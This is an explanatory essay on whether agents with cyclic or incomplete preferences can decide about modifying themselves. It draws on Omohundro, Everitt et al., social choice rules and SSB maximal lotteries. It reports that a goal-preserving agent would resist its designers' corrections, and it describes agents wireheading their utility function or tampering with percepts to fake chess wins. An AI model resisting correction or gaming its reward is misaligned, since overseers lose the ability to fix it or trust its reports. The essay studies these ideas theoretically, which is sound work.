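# Can an agent with cyclic or incomplete preferences reach a definite verdict on changing itself?

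## What does it mean for an agent to judge its own modifications?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence theory, an agent is a system that chooses among actions according to its preferences. Most of its actions change only the world around it, but some may also change the agent, and these are called self-modifications. For example, a program may rewrite its own source code. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) also count a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its software, and even a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The resulting agent is called the successor. An agent that leaves itself alone also has a successor, identical to the present agent, so "no change" is also an option.

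To judge a modification is to choose among possible successors. The agent predicts what each successor would do and compares the results by its current preferences. It does not consider how satisfied the successor would be with its own work. For example, an agent that wants to win chess games could turn itself into one that wants nothing and is always satisfied. Its current preferences would rank this change below staying as it is, because it would win fewer games.

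This picture seems to imply that an agent will keep its current goals, but only if its present preferences put the candidates in some order. Preferences can instead be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. They can also be incomplete, meaning that there are pairs of options the agent neither ranks nor regards as equally good. Whether an agent with either kind of preferences can reach a verdict on changing itself is a question for decision theory and social choice theory (the study of how to combine several rankings into one) at least as much as for AI.

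### Why an agent would keep its goals

The best-known argument comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them, including a tendency to protect their own goals. A goal-seeking system picks actions by their expected results. Changing itself is an action that alters everything the system does from then on. A successor with different goals would work towards different results, which would almost always be worse by the present goals, so the system rejects the change. His later post *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives the example of a system whose goal is to play good chess. If a new goal would mean less chess, the system should resist it.

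In the transcript of a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) makes the argument using a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. He says an agent will preserve its utility function because "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". He also gives the example of a book-loving agent that picks up the goal of burning books from a malicious arsonist. It would then act against what it had cared about. The argument doesn't depend on the agent being attached to itself or fearing change.

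He allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. Storing the function might take so many resources that the agent does better to delete the parts it expects never to use. And an agent might gain from adding a preference for taking revenge even when doing so leaves it worse off, if it can show others this preference and so deter them from harming it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions a milder version of the revenge case, in which an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, to make itself easier to deal with. In all these cases, the agent still judges every candidate by its present utility function, but that function favours a change.

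The weak point is an earlier step in the talk, where Omohundro explains why an agent would remove circular preferences. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so travels in circles at its own expense. Others could also exploit it with a money pump, a series of offers that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with something worse than it could have kept. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would have an incentive to remove such faults from itself. He then assumes that all AIs want to be rational, and only afterwards argues that they keep their utility functions. But removing a circle from one's preferences is itself a self-modification, and the agent that has to approve it still has the circle. The goal-preservation argument can't help at that stage, because the agent doesn't yet have a utility function to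 preserve.

### The formal version

Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. At each step, their agent takes an action, receives a percept (whatever it observes in return), and adds both to its history. A policy is a rule that selects an action for every history. A utility function *u* gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent cares about the sum of these numbers over time, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

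One model of self-modification splits each action into two parts, a world action *a* and the policy π′ that will take over at the next step. The agent leaves itself unchanged by choosing its present policy again. In a second model, the agent chooses its next utility function, which determines its policy. The agent can make any modification at any time. This assumption deliberately overstates what a real system could do, because if an agent with complete freedom refrains from bad modifications, the same result covers agents with less freedom.

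The value of acting and appointing a successor, after history *h*, is then

Q(*h*, (*a*, π′)) = E[ *u*(*hae*) + γ · V^π′(*hae*) ]

where *e* is the percept that comes back, E is the expectation over possible percepts, and V^π′ is the discounted utility to expect once π′ is in charge. The agent chooses the pair (*a*, π′) with the highest Q.

This formula rests on three assumptions. First, the agent uses its current function *u* to score the whole future, including the part that its successor will shape. Second, the agent foresees the effects of the modification, since V^π′ reflects what the successor would really do. Third, *u* gives the same score to two histories that differ only in which modifications took place. The agent's beliefs about percepts also don't depend on modifications.

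The first two assumptions matter most, as the paper shows by dropping each in turn. Without the first, the agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have by then, so its best move is to install a function that returns 1 for everything. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it do this, after which it rates every position as perfect and chess no longer matters to it. Without the second, the agent predicts the future as though it would keep following its present policy whatever it installs. All modifications then look equally good to it, and it may wreck itself by accident.

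The theorem is that, with all three in place, if the agent's first policy maximises Q, then every later policy along the history that actually unfolds chooses actions as good by the *original* utility function as those the first policy would have chosen. The proof goes step by step through time. If a candidate successor would act worse than the original policy after even one possible percept, its expected value is strictly lower, because the agent gives every possible percept a probability above zero, and so an agent that picks the highest value does not pick that candidate.

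This is one kind of reflective stability, which roughly means that an agent builds only successors like itself in some respect. The agent may still change, for example by adopting faster code that behaves the same way, and a successor may contain bad instructions for situations that never come up. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with its percepts, such as by making the chess program report wins that never happened. It does not show that *u* is worth preserving either, and if the designers got *u* wrong, this agent will resist their corrections.

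*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) relaxes the assumption that agents maximise perfectly. It finds that imperfect optimisation can make an agent's alignment deteriorate exponentially through self-modification, whereas inaccurate knowledge does not lead to later misalignment. This is a serious qualification to the 2016 result. However, the paper concerns how well an agent pursues a utility function and does not address whether the agent has one.

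The proof depends on the agent having a utility function. The decisive step compares the values of two candidates and drops the candidate with the lower one. This comparison is always possible because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A finite list of numbers also has a largest member. (For infinite lists of candidates, Everitt and colleagues prove separately that an optimal policy exists.) A utility function therefore always ranks the successors. For an agent without one, the theorem's opening condition, that the first policy maximises Q, has no meaning, so the theorem implies nothing about whether the agent will keep or change its preferences.

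### What a ranking requires

Two properties of preferences decide whether a utility function over outcomes exists. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives standard definitions. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, exactly one of three things holds: the agent prefers the first, it prefers the second, or it is indifferent. They are transitive if, whenever L is at least as good as K and M is at least as good as L, M is also at least as good as K. Given a countable set of outcomes, any preferences with both properties fit some utility function. (Options that involve chance call for two further conditions, continuity and independence, if the agent is to rank gambles by expected utility.)

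Cyclic preferences violate transitivity. The essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of someone choosing pizza toppings who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person cannot give the three toppings scores that match these preferences, because the score for onions would have to be higher than itself.

Preferences can also be incomplete. Hibbard distinguishes "don't care" from "don't know". A voter who knows two candidates well and thinks them equally suited to office doesn't care which of them wins, while a voter who has never heard of either doesn't know. More information might close the second voter's gap, but the gaps that matter for self-modification can remain even when the agent is fully informed. An agent might know exactly what each of two successors would do and still neither prefer one nor find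 them equally good. This relation is usually called a preferential gap.

A gap in an agent's preferences looks much like indifference from the outside, since in both cases the agent has no preference to act on. Slightly improving one option can distinguish the two. Suppose someone can't choose between a flat near work and a flat with a garden, and the landlord of the first takes ten euros off the rent. Someone who was indifferent should now prefer the first flat, so if the person still can't choose, their preferences have a gap.

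Let A be slightly better than A−, and suppose an agent with transitive preferences is indifferent between A− and B. Then A is at least as good as B, because A is better than A− and A− is at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as A, then A− would be at least as good as A, which contradicts the assumption that A is better. So the agent must prefer A to B. If an agent with transitive preferences doesn't prefer A to B, it isn't indifferent between A− and B.

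### Three criteria and four successors

One small example can produce both cyclic and incomplete preferences. An agent can turn itself into any of four successors: A, B, C and A−, where A− is a slightly worse version of A. Any of the four could be the agent's current form without changing the comparisons. The agent judges them by three criteria, each of which ranks all four without ties.

| Place | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
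|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | A− | C | A |
| Third | B | A | A− |
| Fourth | C | A− | B |

The ranking in each column is complete and transitive. An agent with only the first criterion would become A, one with only the second would become B, and one with only the third would become C. The difficulty comes from combining the criteria, which fits Omohundro's remark in the talk that a system's irrationality often comes from conflict between its locally rational parts.

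Two agents combine the columns in different ways. The majority agent prefers one successor to another when the first ranks higher on at least two of the three criteria, while the unanimity agent does so only when the first ranks higher on all three. Each agent compares the four successors in six pairs.

| Pair | Criteria for the first | Criteria for the second | Majority agent | Unanimity agent |
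|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 3 | 2 | A over B | gap |
| B and C | 1, 2 | 3 | B over C | gap |
| C and A | 2, 3 | 1 | C over A | gap |
| A and A− | 1, 2, 3 | none | A over A− | A over A− |
| C and A− | 2, 3 | 1 | C over A− | gap |
| A− and B | 1, 3 | 2 | A− over B | gap |

The majority agent has a preference about every pair, so its preferences are complete. They are not transitive, because it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Removing A would not make them transitive, because A−, B and C also form a cycle.

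The unanimity agent has a single preference, A over A−, and five gaps. The small-improvement test confirms that these are gaps and not indifference. The agent has no preference between B and A−, and it still has none between B and A, even though it prefers A to A−. No utility function can represent this. The function would have to give A a higher number than A−, so B's number would differ from at least one of them, and the function would rank B above or below that option.

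A successor is undominated if the agent strictly prefers no available option to it. The majority agent strictly prefers C to A, A to B, B to C, and both A and C to A−, so no successor is undominated. For the unanimity agent, A, B and C are all undominated and only A− is not, which leaves too many successors for a verdict.

Hibbard concludes that agents need complete and transitive preferences to be able to choose actions. This is too strong as a general claim. If a fifth successor came first on all three criteria, both agents would choose it, despite any cycles or gaps in their preferences among the other four. Hibbard is right when he says more carefully that such agents *may* be unable to decide. The four successors above are an example, because the cycles and gaps there affect the top options.

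The unanimity agent's three survivors, A, B and C, are also not tied, because its preferences do not rank them as equally good. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues lets an agent break ties however it likes, which is harmless because tied successors have equal value by the original utility function. If the unanimity agent picks B, it has picked something it does not rank below A, which is a weaker assurance than having picked something just as good.

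## What can an agent choose when its ranking of successors runs in a circle?

One successor beats another if the agent strictly prefers it. The simplest way to pick a successor is to take an undominated one, meaning one that no other beats. The majority agent has no undominated successor, because each of the four, including its present form, loses to another.

If an agent's preferences contain no cycle, any finite list of options includes at least one that nothing beats. The agent can find such an option by starting anywhere on the list, moving to an option that beats the current one, and repeating. The search never returns to an option it has left, so it must eventually stop, and it stops only when nothing beats the current option. The majority agent's preferences do contain a cycle, so its search can go from A to C to B and back to A forever.

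In an election, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though no single voter's ranking runs in a circle. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019) point out in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* that the same thing can happen to one person weighing the attributes of risky options. The rules that social choice theorists devised for elections therefore fit the majority agent, with criteria in place of voters. Each rule replaces the requirement that no other option beats the chosen one with a weaker condition that at least one option always meets.

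### The top cycle

The top cycle is the smallest set of options whose members all beat everything outside the set. If a single option beats all the others, it forms the top cycle by itself, so the rule selects the same option as ordinary choice would.

For the majority agent, the top cycle contains all four successors, even A−, an obviously inferior copy of A. The set of A, B and C fails the definition because B does not beat A−, which criteria 1 and 3 both rank above B. Every other set smaller than the full list fails too.

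An option belongs to the top cycle if a chain of wins leads from it to every other option. A− belongs because it beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, even though all three criteria rank A− below A. A much worse copy of A would also belong, as long as two criteria still ranked it above B.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, describes the same failure in a money pump. She uses Thomas Schwartz's rule, which picks out the top cycle whenever the agent has no ties. Her example has the same structure as the majority agent's preferences, with the names B and C swapped. Her version of A− is A minus a small sum of money, which is what an agent has left after being pumped. The rule allows that outcome because it is part of the cycle.

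The top cycle therefore violates a very modest requirement, that an agent should not pick an option when another available option is better by every one of the agent's criteria. Its advantage is caution, since any option it excludes loses to every option it keeps. On this menu it excludes nothing, so it does not help the agent choose.

### The uncovered set

A stricter rule compares how two options do against all the others. One option covers another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats. The uncovered set contains the options that no other option covers. Thoma traces the rule to Nicholas Miller's 1980 work on tournaments and majority voting.

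A covers A−, because A beats A− and also beats B, the only successor that A− beats. Nothing covers A, B or C. Only C beats A, but C does not beat B, which A beats. Only A and A− beat B, but neither beats C, which B beats. Only B beats C, but B does not beat A, which C beats.

| Successor | Beats | Loses to | In the top cycle | In the uncovered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, A− | C | yes | yes |
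| B | C | A, A− | yes | yes |
| C | A, A− | B | yes | yes |
| A− | B | A, C | yes | no |

When there are no ties, the uncovered set always has at least one member, because an option with the most wins cannot be covered. Any option that covered it would have all of its wins plus a win over it, and so would have more wins than it does.

The rule also keeps the majority agent from choosing any successor that is worse than another option on all its criteria. Suppose all the criteria rank Y above X, and a majority of them rank X above some third option Z. Each criterion is an orderly ranking, so those that rank X above Z also rank Y above Z. Y therefore beats X and everything that X beats, which means that Y covers X. The rule rejects A− in the example for this reason.

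The rule's drawback is that it somewhat oddly allows B and forbids A−, even though the agent prefers A− to B. It allows B because B beats C, which neither A nor A− does, and it forbids A− because A beats every option that A− beats. Losing to another option, even a forbidden one, is not enough to rule B out.

### Why three candidates are not a verdict

The uncovered set leaves A, B and C, and the agent can become only one of them. A sharper rule based on the same comparisons can't settle the choice, because the three successors occupy matching positions. Rename A as B, B as C and C as A, and the statement "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" stays the same. A rule that picked A would have to pick B after the renaming, since B is now the label for the same successor. But the comparisons haven't changed, so the rule would also have to pick A. Using the criteria behind the comparisons doesn't help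 either. Leaving A− aside, each successor comes first on one criterion, second on another and last on the third, and each win is by two criteria to one. A rule could treat the three alike by choosing at random, but it would not then single out a particular successor.

Keeping A− on the list does break the symmetry, and an agent could try to exploit this by counting wins. A and C have two each, B and A− have one each, and C wins the tie because it beats A. But if the list instead includes B−, a slightly worse copy of B that every criterion ranks directly below it, A and B have two wins each, and A wins the tie because it beats B. Counting wins gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on which inferior copy is on the list. Since the agent has no reason to choose either copy, the answer hardly follows from what the agent cares about.

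### Can cyclic preferences be rational?

One response is that the agent's cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) supports this with a money pump that works even on an agent that knows in advance what decisions it will face. In some possible situation, an otherwise rational agent with cyclic preferences would pay for something it could have kept for free.

The inference needs the further premise that a rational agent always acts on its preferences. Bales (2017), in *Expanding the bounds of rationality*, rejects the argument at about this point, holding that the proper default response to a money pump is to fault the agent's way of deciding rather than its preferences. That seems right as far as the logic goes, but a defender of cyclic preferences must then describe a better way of deciding.

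The test case is the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* sets out in full. A man wears a device that sends electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may try all the settings and then decide whether to move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. But the top settings are excruciating, and he prefers stopping at 0 to stopping at 1,000, even with ten million dollars. His preferences therefore form a cycle with 1,001 members, and he ends in agony if he follows them week by week.

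The case is hard because the self-torturer isn't confused or weak-willed. He takes each step because of something he cares about. *Self-Defeating Self-Governance* (Andreou 2023) connects cyclic and incomplete preferences with behaviour that defeats the agent's own values, even though nothing alien to the agent guides that behaviour.

In another chapter of the same book, *Instrumental Rationality Revamped* (2023), Andreou argues that such an agent's preferences can be rational but that the agent must still show restraint. She distinguishes relational judgements, which compare options as preferences do, from categorial judgements, which place an option in a class such as "good" or "terrible". Wherever the self-torturer stops, he will prefer some other setting, but he can avoid ending up in an unnecessarily low class.

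He can't tell when to stop from the categories alone, because their boundaries are vague. No single click takes him from a clearly good setting to one that is clearly only okay, so if he judged one click at a time, he would find no reason to refuse any. Andreou therefore applies the standard to the whole series of choices. As Thoma reports it, the series should not leave the agent in a worse category than the agent could have reached, barring unexpected developments. This contradicts time-slice rationality, the view that the demands of rationality apply only to an agent at a single moment.

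Thoma accepts the shift to whole series but doubts that the categories are needed. She argues that the uncovered set can replace them, using preferences alone. A setting with mild pain and a fair amount of money should cover one of the agonising settings, because the man prefers it both to that setting and to the slightly lower, still agonising settings that the agonising one beats. She proposes that an agent with cyclic preferences must not foreseeably end a series of choices at a covered option. In a money pump, this rule excludes A− and permits A, B and C.

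Neither proposal narrows an agent's choice of successor to fewer than three candidates unless something else is wrong with one of them. If the agent puts A, B, C and A− all in the class "good", the categories exclude none of them, not even A−. Thoma notes this gap, and notes that Andreou fills it with a separate principle against ending up with an option that is identical to another except for being worse in one respect. That principle would exclude A− if A− is A with a single added flaw, such as slower code.

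If the agent instead thinks A is great and the others merely good, the categories single out A. But the agent also prefers C to A, and so prefers a merely good successor to a great one. The same conflict arises if B or C is the only great one, because for every option in a cycle there is another the agent prefers. Thoma takes such a mismatch as a sign that either the preference or the classification is a mistake. If she is right, categories can single out a member of a three-way cycle only when the agent's attitudes contain an error. Andreou's view is much more persuasive for the self-torturer, whose long cycle contains many plainly terrible settings, than for three successors that are all acceptable.

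### Choosing against a pairwise preference

An obvious objection to both defences is that the agent's choice from the full menu can contradict its preference between two of the options. For example, it might choose A from the full menu but choose C if offered only A and C.

Whichever of the four successors the majority agent picks, some other successor beats it, and the agent would pick that other one if offered only those two. So whatever rule it uses to choose from all four, an agent that follows its preferences in pairs will reject a successor from some menu of two that it accepted from the menu of four, where that successor had more rivals.

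Thoma answers that acting against a preference is already unavoidable in a single choice from the full menu, so a rule that requires it in a series of pairwise choices is no more objectionable. This is only partly convincing. In the single choice, whichever option the agent picks, it prefers another available one. But at the last step of a series, the agent may face only A and C, and it could then take the one it prefers. To take the other, it has to give weight to options that are no longer available. Someone who accepts time-slice rationality will deny that it has any reason to do so.

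Still, an agent whose choice from three options conflicts with its choice from two isn't necessarily confused. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a fund manager who rewards whichever broker's portfolio earns the most over the year. Portfolio P yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. Q yields $3 million for certain. R yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. The outcomes are independent. In a two-way contest, P beats Q with probability 2/3, Q beats R with probability 2/3, and R beats P with probability 5/9. So someone who wants the likelier winner of each contest should choose in a circle.

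When all three portfolios compete at once, the same aim gives a clear answer. R comes first when it yields $5 million, which has probability 3/9. P comes first when it yields $4 million and R yields only $2 million, which has probability 4/9. Q comes first with the remaining probability of 2/9. P is therefore the best choice, although R would be the better choice against P alone. These two results are consistent because adding Q means a portfolio must beat two rivals instead of one.

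The majority agent can't use the fund manager's solution, because A, B and C each come first on exactly one of its criteria. It also has only a rule for comparing pairs, whereas the fund manager's aim of finishing first applies to contests of any size.

Thoma's own view of preferences suggests a similar conclusion. She thinks preferences are fallible summaries of an agent's attitudes to the various aspects of its options, and that rational choice ultimately depends on those attitudes. People usually begin a hard decision by considering the reasons for and against each option, and form a preference only near the end. It also seems irrational to choose an option that is worse in some respects and better in none, even for someone who prefers it. For the majority agent, the underlying attitudes are the three criteria. They give it a clear reason not to become A−, but they don't settle which of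 the other three successors it should become.

### Whether people's cycles are real

Experimenters have tested whether people have cyclic preferences by asking them to choose between options two at a time. Circular answers are weak evidence by themselves, because someone who compared three options by tossing a coin for each pair would answer in a circle a quarter of the time. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

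A person might also have an orderly ranking that keeps changing. Suppose someone compares A, B and C in pairs, and for each pair picks one of the three criteria at random and answers by that criterion alone. They will choose A over B two times in three, and likewise B over C and C over A. Their three answers will form this cycle 8 times in 27, or about 30% of the time, although each answer came from a ranking without a cycle. Their choices can therefore look a lot like the majority agent's.

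Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, found that people's choices in a classic type of intransitivity experiment were consistent with rankings that vary but never run in a circle. They concluded that researchers should focus on simple models built on orderly rankings instead of inventing new intransitive ones.

Researchers disagree about how to separate variation from real cycles. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing mixture models of transitive preference*, contrasts the assumption that people draw a new ranking for every choice with an approach in which they have one true set of preferences during a block of questions but make random errors. On the second approach, asking each question twice helps identify real cycles, since random errors should seldom produce the same cycle both times.

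Butler and Pogrebna tested 100 students at the University of Warwick for cyclic preferences. They built ten sets of three lotteries that they expected to produce cycles, and added an eleventh set as a control. Each lottery had three equally likely money prizes. The students answered all 33 pairwise questions, ranked the lotteries within each set, did an unrelated task, and then repeated the questions and rankings. Each student was paid according to one randomly drawn question, so careless answers could cost them money.

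Across the ten sets, 26.5% of the answer patterns were cycles, compared with 6% in the control. The set with the most cycles offered X, with prizes of £15, £15 and £3; Y, a guaranteed £10; and Z, with prizes of £27, £5 and £5. About 60% of the patterns there were cycles, and the usual one was Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z.

The average of 26.5% is close to what coin-tossing would produce, so the repeated answers are better evidence. In 366 of 1,000 cases a student gave the same three answers both times, and 117 of these repeated patterns (32%) were cycles. If the cycles came from random slips by people with orderly preferences, their share should have fallen among the repeated patterns. The more consistent half of the students also produced more cycles than the other half, an average of 6.2 against 4.6 out of a possible 20. These results are good evidence against simple error but weaker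 evidence against varying rankings, because a person who draws a new criterion for each question would also repeat the cycle more often than any other pattern.

The students' rankings of all three lotteries provide a better test. Someone whose ranking varies but is always orderly picks Y from the three only when their current ranking puts Y above both X and Z. Y therefore can't come first of the three more often than it beats Z alone. In the most productive set, the students chose Y over Z in 35.5% of the pairwise questions but ranked Y first of the three 48.5% of the time. Measured the same way, the excess is smaller in the other four sets to which Butler and Pogrebna applied the test.

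Butler and Pogrebna read their results as favouring truly cyclic preferences over noise. The results do rule out the possibility that people draw from a fixed pool of non-cyclic rankings in the same way for every menu. But there are clear signs that people weighed the lotteries differently when a third one was present. In that set, 97 of the 129 pairwise choices of Z over Y were reversed in the corresponding three-way rankings. Butler and Pogrebna themselves suggest that people form many of their preferences while answering, partly in response to the options in front of them.

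The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober analysed choices among options from an older type of experiment. Butler and Pogrebna looked for lotteries that would produce cycles, and a small pilot had already shown that the set with the £27 prize was especially likely to produce them. In their control set, 51 students gave the same orderly pattern twice and only one repeated a cycle. So cycles in human choice are probably more than noise, but they seem to depend heavily on the particular trade-off.

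## Can a random choice give a cyclic agent a definite answer?

The majority agent could roll a die and become A on a one or two, B on a three or four, and C on a five or six. This treats the three successors alike, but the agent still has to ask whether it prefers something else to rolling the die. To answer, it needs preferences about lotteries, which give each option a probability, as well as about successors. Becoming A for certain is also a lottery, with all the probability on A.

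The agent's preferences between successors don't determine its preferences between lotteries. Suppose it compares the die roll with becoming A for certain. The roll gives it a one-in-three chance of becoming C, which it prefers to A, and an equal chance of becoming B, which it likes less than A. Whether the chance of C outweighs the chance of B depends on how strong the two preferences are.

### Utility for pairs of options

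In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, which represents such strengths. An SSB function φ gives a number to each pair of options, rather than to each option as an ordinary utility function does. The number φ(x, y) measures how strongly the agent prefers x to y. It is positive if the agent prefers x, negative if the agent prefers y, and zero if the agent is indifferent.

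"Skew-symmetric" means that φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y), so if φ(A, B) is 1, then φ(B, A) is −1. "Bilinear" means that the values for lotteries are averages. To compare lotteries *p* and *q*, the agent takes every pair of results that the two could produce, and weights the strength for each pair by its probability:

φ(*p*, *q*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*(i) *q*(j) φ(i, j)

Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), as Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer note in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*. Then φ(A, B), φ(B, C) and φ(C, A) add up to zero, because each utility is added once and subtracted once. A general φ doesn't have this restriction, so all three can be positive, as a cycle requires. Only the ratios between strengths matter, since doubling every number leaves the preferences unchanged.

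An agent's preferences between lotteries fit some SSB function if they meet three conditions, which Brandl (2018) sets out in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory*. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers *p* to *q* and *q* to *r*, it finds some mixture of *p* and *r* exactly as good as *q*. Convexity requires, among other things, that if the agent prefers *p* to both *q* and *r*, it also prefers *p* to any mixture of *q* and *r*. Symmetry roughly means that the strength of a preference is the same whichever option the agent considers first. Fishburn was unsure whether symmetry was a testable claim or just a convention.

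None of these conditions requires transitivity. In a later survey, *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*, Fishburn (1991) writes that some theorists attribute cycles to careless choices or faulty experiments, while others think cycles can come from reasoned comparison. SSB utility was designed to allow for cycles that come from reasoned comparison.

### The lottery that nothing beats

A lottery *p* is maximal if, for every option j,

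Σᵢ *p*(i) φ(i, j) ≥ 0

The left side is φ(*p*, j), so the condition means the agent prefers no option to *p*. It also prefers no other lottery to *p*, because the value of *p* against a lottery is an average of its values against single options, and none of those values is negative.

The proof that every finite list of options has a maximal lottery uses a game. Two players each name a successor without knowing the other's choice. If the first player names x and the second names y, the second pays the first φ(x, y) euros. If φ(x, y) is negative, the first instead pays the second its absolute value. Both players may use a lottery to choose.

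John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every game of this kind has a value *v*. The first player has a lottery that brings in at least *v* on average whatever the second does, and the second player has a lottery that keeps the first player's average at *v* or below. Here *v* must be zero. If the first player could guarantee more than zero, the second could use the same lottery, and the average payment would then be φ(*p*, *p*), which is zero. If the second player could keep the first below zero, the first could copy the second's lottery, and the average would again be zero. So the first player has a lottery that averages at least zero against every successor the second might name, and such a lottery is maximal by definition. The game is used only in the proof, so the agent doesn't need to have or imagine an opponent.

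Brandl also gives a new proof of the minimax theorem that explains more about the lottery's structure. For any odd-sized group of options, there are weights, not all zero, that balance exactly against each member of the group. Some weights may be negative, and some option outside the group may beat the mixture, but reversing the agent's preferences between a suitable set of options and all the rest fixes both problems. Each odd-sized group therefore gives a maximal lottery for one altered version of the agent. With four options, there are eight odd-sized groups and eight versions, counting the unaltered one. Brandl shows that no two groups give a lottery for the same version, so every version has one, including the original. A limiting argument covers the special cases in which strengths cancel out.

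For the majority agent, a natural measure of preference strength is the number of criteria that favor an option minus the number against it. The table shows how strongly the agent prefers each row option to each column option.

| | A | B | C | A− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A− | −3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| One third each on A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

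The last row averages the rows for A, B and C. It contains no negative number, so the die roll is a maximal lottery.

The die roll *p* is also the only maximal lottery. Suppose a lottery *q* is maximal too. The agent then prefers neither to the other, so φ(*p*, *q*) is zero. Because the die roll scores 0 against A, B and C and 1 against A−, φ(*p*, *q*) equals the probability that *q* gives to A−, so *q* gives A− no probability. If the agent doesn't prefer A to *q*, then *q* must give C at least as much probability as B. Likewise, *q* must give A at least as much as C for the agent not to prefer B, and B at least as much as A for the agent not to prefer C. All three probabilities are therefore equal, so *q* is the die roll.

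The lottery gives A− no chance, as one would hope, and including A− doesn't affect the other probabilities. If the list contained B−, a slightly worse copy of B, instead of A−, the lottery would still give A, B and C a one-third chance each. Counting wins gave different answers in these two cases.

The lottery also avoids the conflict between choices from the full menu and choices from pairs, which affected every choice of a single successor. An agent that picks the die roll from the full menu, and C when only A and C are available, hasn't reversed itself, because the die roll isn't available once B is gone. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, prove that this consistency holds generally for an agent that chooses its most preferred lotteries. If the agent chooses a lottery from a menu, it still chooses that lottery when the menu shrinks, as long as the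 lottery remains available. It also chooses a lottery from two menus combined if it chooses that lottery from each of them separately.

A maximal lottery doesn't always involve chance. Brandl and colleagues show that a single option is the unique maximal lottery exactly when the agent strictly prefers it to each of the others. There can be more than one maximal lottery, but only when strengths balance exactly. If the majority agent dropped criterion 1, for instance, the other two criteria would disagree about B and C, and every mixture of B and C would be maximal.

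When the list of options is long and the preferences have no underlying order, the lottery rarely picks one option with certainty. Brandl calculates that when the strengths of the preferences are drawn at random, every odd-sized group of options is equally likely to be the one the lottery draws from, and even-sized groups have no chance. With three options, there is a single winner three times in four. With ten, only ten of the 512 odd-sized groups have one member, so there is a single winner about 2% of the time. Real preferences are usually more orderly, but an agent with many candidates and many conflicting criteria could expect to face a lottery fairly often.

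### When the strengths differ

Now let φ(A, B) = 1, φ(B, C) = 2 and φ(C, A) = 3, and write *a*, *b* and *c* for the probabilities of A, B and C. The lottery must score at least zero against each successor:

- against A, 3*c* − *b* ≥ 0
- against B, *a* − 2*c* ≥ 0
- against C, 2*b* − 3*a* ≥ 0

Rearranged, these become *c* ≥ *b*/3, *b*/3 ≥ *a*/2 and *a*/2 ≥ *c*, so *a*/2, *b*/3 and *c* must all be equal. The probabilities are therefore 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. Here, as in any three-way cycle, each successor's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two.

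C has the strongest win in the cycle, by 3 over A, but it gets the smallest share. If the preference for C over A grew from 3 to 97, the shares would be 2% for A, 97% for B and 1% for C. The stronger preference lowers A's share. C then gains little from beating A, because A is rarely chosen, and it still loses to B. The agent should therefore almost certainly become B, even though it prefers A to B. This follows from the definition, but someone who reads a strong preference for C over A as evidence in favour of C will find it hard to accept.

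### Where the strengths come from

An agent that knows only which of two successors it prefers has no obvious way to say how strong that preference is. Brandl and Brandt show that the strength can come from counting. They start from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about combining several people's rankings into one collective preference. Arrow set three conditions: a preference that everyone shares should carry over to the collective (Pareto optimality), the collective preference between two options should depend only on how people compare those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives), and no single person should dictate the result. With three or more options, no method meets all three conditions if the collective preference has to be transitive.

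Brandl and Brandt give up transitivity and let the options include lotteries. They require preferences between lotteries to meet the three conditions for SSB utility, and they strengthen Arrow's ban on dictators to anonymity, which means treating everyone alike. They also assume that people can hold a wide enough variety of preferences and that there are at least five conceivable options, though any given menu may be shorter. Exactly one method of combining people's preferences then meets all the conditions. Under this method, each person prefers the lottery that is more likely to produce the option they rank higher, and the strength of the group's preference for one option over another is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. Its top choices are the maximal lotteries.

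If we replace people with criteria, these are the strengths in the table above. Each criterion contributes 1 or −1 to every pair, so the agent never has to measure how strongly a criterion favours anything. The theorem rules out such intensities for individual criteria, but the combined preferences still have intensities.

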